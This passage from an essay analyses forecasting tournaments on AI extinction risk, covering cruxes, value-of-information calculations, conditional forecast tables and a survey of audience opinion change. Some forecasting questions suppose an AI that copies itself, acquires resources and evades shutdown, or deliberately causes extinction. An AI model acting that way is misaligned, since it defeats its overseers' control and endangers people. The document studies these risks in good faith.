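Rosenberg and colleagues also looked for cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change people's estimates of the risk of catastrophe. Participants and organisers suggested about 250 ideas. The organisers turned the most promising into forecasting questions, nearly all with answers due by 2030. They measured each question's value of information, which is how much a person expects the answer to improve their forecast of the catastrophe.

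The measure uses a logarithmic score. A forecaster's penalty is minus the base-10 logarithm of the probability they gave to whatever happened, so it is zero for someone who was certain and right. Suppose a person gives catastrophe a 10% chance. The penalty will be 1 if it happens and 0.046 if it does not, so the expected penalty is

0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.046 = 0.141

Now suppose this person thinks that a certain warning sign has a 20% chance of appearing by 2030. If it appears, their forecast will rise to 30%, and if it doesn't, it will fall to 5%. These average to 10%, as they should. The expected penalty is 0.265 for a forecast of 30% and 0.086 for one of 5%, so the penalty they can expect once they know about the sign is

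0.2 × 0.265 + 0.8 × 0.086 = 0.122

The value of information is the difference, 0.019. Knowing for certain whether the catastrophe will happen would remove the whole 0.141, so this crux provides about 14% of the maximum.

A more alarming sign can be worth less if it is unlikely to appear. A sign that would raise the forecast to 50% but has only a 1% chance of appearing provides less than 2% of the maximum value. Rosenberg and colleagues therefore distinguish cruxes from "red flags", events that would change people's minds dramatically but probably won't happen.

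The table gives the medians for six of the questions, with the worried group first in each pair. Each figure is a separate median, so the figures in a row may not be exactly consistent with each other.

| By 2030 | Chance of "yes" | Worried group's risk estimate if yes / if no | Skeptics' risk estimate if yes / if no | Share of maximum value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR or a similar group finds that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 25% / 1% | 25% / 22.8% | 1% / 0.1% | 1.35% / 0.90% |
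| Three of five named AI safety researchers halve their risk estimates | 20% / 3% | 6% / 32.4% | 0.1% / 0.1% | 2.43% / 0% |
| The median XPT superforecaster puts the risk at 5% or more | 30% / 5% | 28% / 16.7% | 1% / 0.02% | 0.43% / 1.15% |
| Two major powers are formally at war for at least a year | 11.5% / 2% | 40% / 18.9% | 0.2% / 0.12% | 2.04% / 0% |
| AI solves one of several famous mathematical problems | 10% / 20% | 20% / 23.8% | 0.12% / 0.10% | 0.29% / 0% |
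| US economic growth averages at least 4% a year | 25% / 10% | 25% / 25% | 0.1% / 0.1% | 0% / 0% |

Individual participants' best questions did better than these group medians, providing 5.3% of the maximum for the median worried participant and 9.5% for the median skeptic.

Of the questions due to be resolved by 2030, each group would learn most from whether people like its own members changed their minds. The median skeptic would not update if the safety researchers became much less worried. Rosenberg and colleagues think people were treating a change in trusted colleagues' opinions as a sign of new evidence, rather than planning to follow the crowd. Giving more weight to trusted colleagues can be reasonable, but it involves the same kind of distrust that keeps the two people in the coin game from agreeing. If each side discounts the other's judgment, learning what the other believes gives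 it little reason to change its own view.

### How much the best crux would close

A second measure is how much closer the answer to a question should bring two people's estimates. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate it with a skeptic called Blake, who put the risk at 0.2%, and a worried participant called Yael, who put it at 22.9%. The question is whether METR or a similar group will find the dangerous capabilities in the first row of the table. Yael's estimate would rise to 30.5% if one does and fall to 19.4% if none does. Blake's would stay at about 0.2% either way.

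Yael gave "yes" a 31.5% chance and Blake gave it 15%, which the measure combines into 22%. Weighting the two possible gaps by this probability gives an expected gap of about 21.7 percentage points, one point less than the original 22.7. On the logarithmic scale that Rosenberg and colleagues use, the reduction is 5.35%, one of the best results for any question.

The reduction is small partly because a rational person can't expect to change their mind in a particular direction. Yael's own probabilities imply an average future estimate of 0.315 × 30.5 + 0.685 × 19.4 = 22.9%, the same as Yael's current estimate. The gap narrows only because the combined 22% is lower than Yael's 31.5%, which makes reassuring news likelier than Yael thinks. Similarly, a skeptic at 0.1% cannot consistently expect more than a 10% chance of reaching 1%, because a 10% chance of 1% already contributes 0.1% to the average.

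Near-term facts could still have mattered far more than they did. In another example from Rosenberg and colleagues, one person puts the risk at 1% and another at 40%, but they disagree only about whether AI will cause explosive economic growth by 2030. Both would raise their estimate to 90% if it did and lower it to below 1% if it did not, so learning the answer would remove over 99% of their disagreement. No question in the project came close to removing that much, which suggests that most of the dispute is about something other than what happens by 2030.

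Some answers could narrow the disagreement much more than their expected effect suggests. If METR finds the dangerous capabilities, the median skeptic's forecast would rise from 0.1% to 1%, while the median worried participant's would stay at 25%. The gap in log-odds would fall from 5.8 to 3.5. The expected effect is small because skeptics gave such a finding only a 1% chance.

Other answers would widen the gap between the groups. The question expected to widen it most was whether the safety researchers will halve their estimates. A worried participant called Riley would fall from 30% to 15% if they did and rise to 33.8% if they did not, while a skeptic called Claire would not change her estimate either way. Both thought the researchers were unlikely to halve their estimates, so the gap between Riley and Claire should grow from 30 points to about 33.

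The question about mathematics covered the unsolved Millennium Prize problems. djbinder reports in *Quantifying the mathocalypse* that AI has since solved two of them, the Navier–Stokes problem and the Riemann hypothesis, though the rules leave the formal decision to a panel at Open Philanthropy. The skeptics had given this a higher chance than the worried group had, but the conditional forecasts suggest that learning of it would not change either group's median forecast of extinction much. An event that proves forecasters wrong about AI progress can therefore leave their disagreement about extinction almost unchanged.

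These measures assume that people know how they would react to future events, and there is reason to doubt this. The organisers asked participants to estimate the risk from AI if AI disasters killed increasing numbers of people. The worried group's median estimate was 37% when participants had ten minutes to consider the question, and 17% when they had about an hour for essentially the same question. Some of them may have reasoned that a visible disaster would provoke a strong response. The worried group also expected new AI policies to affect their estimates very little, but several members later lowered their estimates because of the attention policymakers were paying to AI. Many cruxes could easily have ranked differently with a different set of 22 people.

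### Where the two sides come closer

The groups differed less about other kinds of harm. When asked whether AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, the worried group gave a median of 32% and the skeptics 1%. That gap is still large, so the possibility of a few survivors explains only part of the dispute, as in the XPT.

Rosenberg and colleagues then asked about a wider set of bad outcomes over a thousand years, including extinction, the loss of half the population, and average well-being falling below 4 on a ten-point scale.

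| When AI causes one of these outcomes | Worried group | Skeptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Not by 3023 | 60% | 70% |

For the period before 2100, the gap in log-odds is 1.9, about a third of the gap on existential catastrophe. The skeptics put most of the danger in later centuries. They expected AI to need people for a long tail of difficult tasks, and to gain physical abilities more slowly than mental ones. They also thought society might choose not to use powerful AI widely, and their median probability for this by 2100 was 20%, compared with 4% in the worried group.

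The skeptics were more pessimistic than the worried group about human misuse of AI. They gave a 4% chance, twice the worried group's figure, that it will cause a large fall in well-being by 2100. The groups differed most on whether an AI system will deliberately cause extinction, to which the worried group gave a 12% chance and the skeptics 0.02%. This pattern suggests a specific disagreement about what goals AI systems will have and how quickly they could act on them, since general optimism or pessimism can't explain it.

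### When newcomers hear the arguments

Most participants in these projects already had opinions about AI risk. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of a less specialised audience at Harvard in March 2026. Nate Soares, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke for 13 minutes about the danger of extinction. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics, then raised counterarguments in a conversation of about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions. Before and after the event, respondents chose one of seven ranges for the probability that AI will cause extinction or a similar loss of human power if companies develop it largely unimpeded.

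Of the 89 people who completed both surveys, 29 moved up and six moved down. The median rose from the range of 40–60% to that of 60–80%. People who knew less about the subject moved more:

| Earlier familiarity with the arguments | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
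| Expert, by their own description | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

This is roughly what we would expect if arguments work as information, which affects people most the first time they hear it. It would help explain why the participants in the adversarial collaboration hardly changed their views, since they already knew many of the arguments when they started.

But there was no control group, and other explanations are possible. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that an audience that has just listened to a speaker may feel pressure to agree, even in an anonymous poll. Another 40 people answered only the first survey, and they may have been less impressed. The organisers also asked about familiarity only after the event, when people impressed by the talk might have felt they had known little before. And a single event can't show how far the same audience would have moved down after an hour with a persuasive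 skeptic. If newcomers follow whichever side they hear first, their movement is poor evidence about the danger.

Who delivers an argument may matter too. *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* reports that people who believed their debate opponent was an AI system had 37% higher odds of moving towards the opponent's view than those who believed it was a person. The estimate is uncertain, with a range of 3% to 83%, and the belief may not have caused the movement. But if people concede more readily to an opponent without a social identity, some of the stubbornness in the XPT could come from team membership rather than the arguments.

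Evidence can change even firm beliefs when the dispute is about checkable facts. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* cites earlier work in which conversations with an AI system that tailored its evidence to each person substantially and durably weakened belief in conspiracy theories. Whether a future AI system will want to kill everyone can't be checked that way, so neither the worried group nor the skeptics had equivalent evidence to offer.

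### What a failure to agree implies

One reader who commented on the institute's summary argued against the worried group. The reader said that long, complicated arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that an argument that fails to persuade people with a good forecasting record is probably not an exception. The reader added that the worried group has more at stake personally, because if they are right, they are among the most important people in history.

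The point about incentives is fair, but the experiments don't establish the conclusion. The skeptics put in more hours and also failed to persuade the worried group, so the same reasoning would count against the skeptics' arguments. That reasoning favors the skeptics only if their record on short-run questions carries over to questions about extinction, which is the point in dispute. Another reader suggested that the worried group needs longer arguments because it predicts a break with the past, while the skeptics can point out that nothing like this has happened before. That makes the worried group's position harder to defend in a debate, whether or not it is true.

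The forecasters' failure to converge does not show that any of them was irrational. Researchers with opposing theories seldom convert one another, even when they run new experiments together. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, a survey of participants in such projects, about 34% reported some change in belief, 24% reported none, and 41% said it was complicated. The forecasters had no new experiment to interpret, only each other's reasons, most of which they could already have read.

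Convergence would have been just as hard to interpret. If the groups had both arrived at 3%, it might have been because they shared evidence, were tired of arguing, or did not want to stand out. The skeptic who doubled an estimate because others were higher might have been sensibly averaging out noise or merely conforming, and the new estimate would be the same either way. Agreement would also have hidden any error that both groups shared.

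A better experiment would separate these causes by randomly assigning forecasters to three groups. The first would answer the same questions again after a month, the second would see only the opposing side's estimates, and the third would see the opposing side's reasons without any estimates. The first group would show how much people's answers vary on their own. If the second group's answers moved further than the first's, people would be responding to what others think, and if the third group's did, they would be responding to the arguments. Keeping answers private would reduce the pressure to conform, and a follow-up some months later would show whether the changes last. Including questions that resolve within a year or two would show whether the people who changed their estimates became more accurate, which estimates for 2100 can't show.
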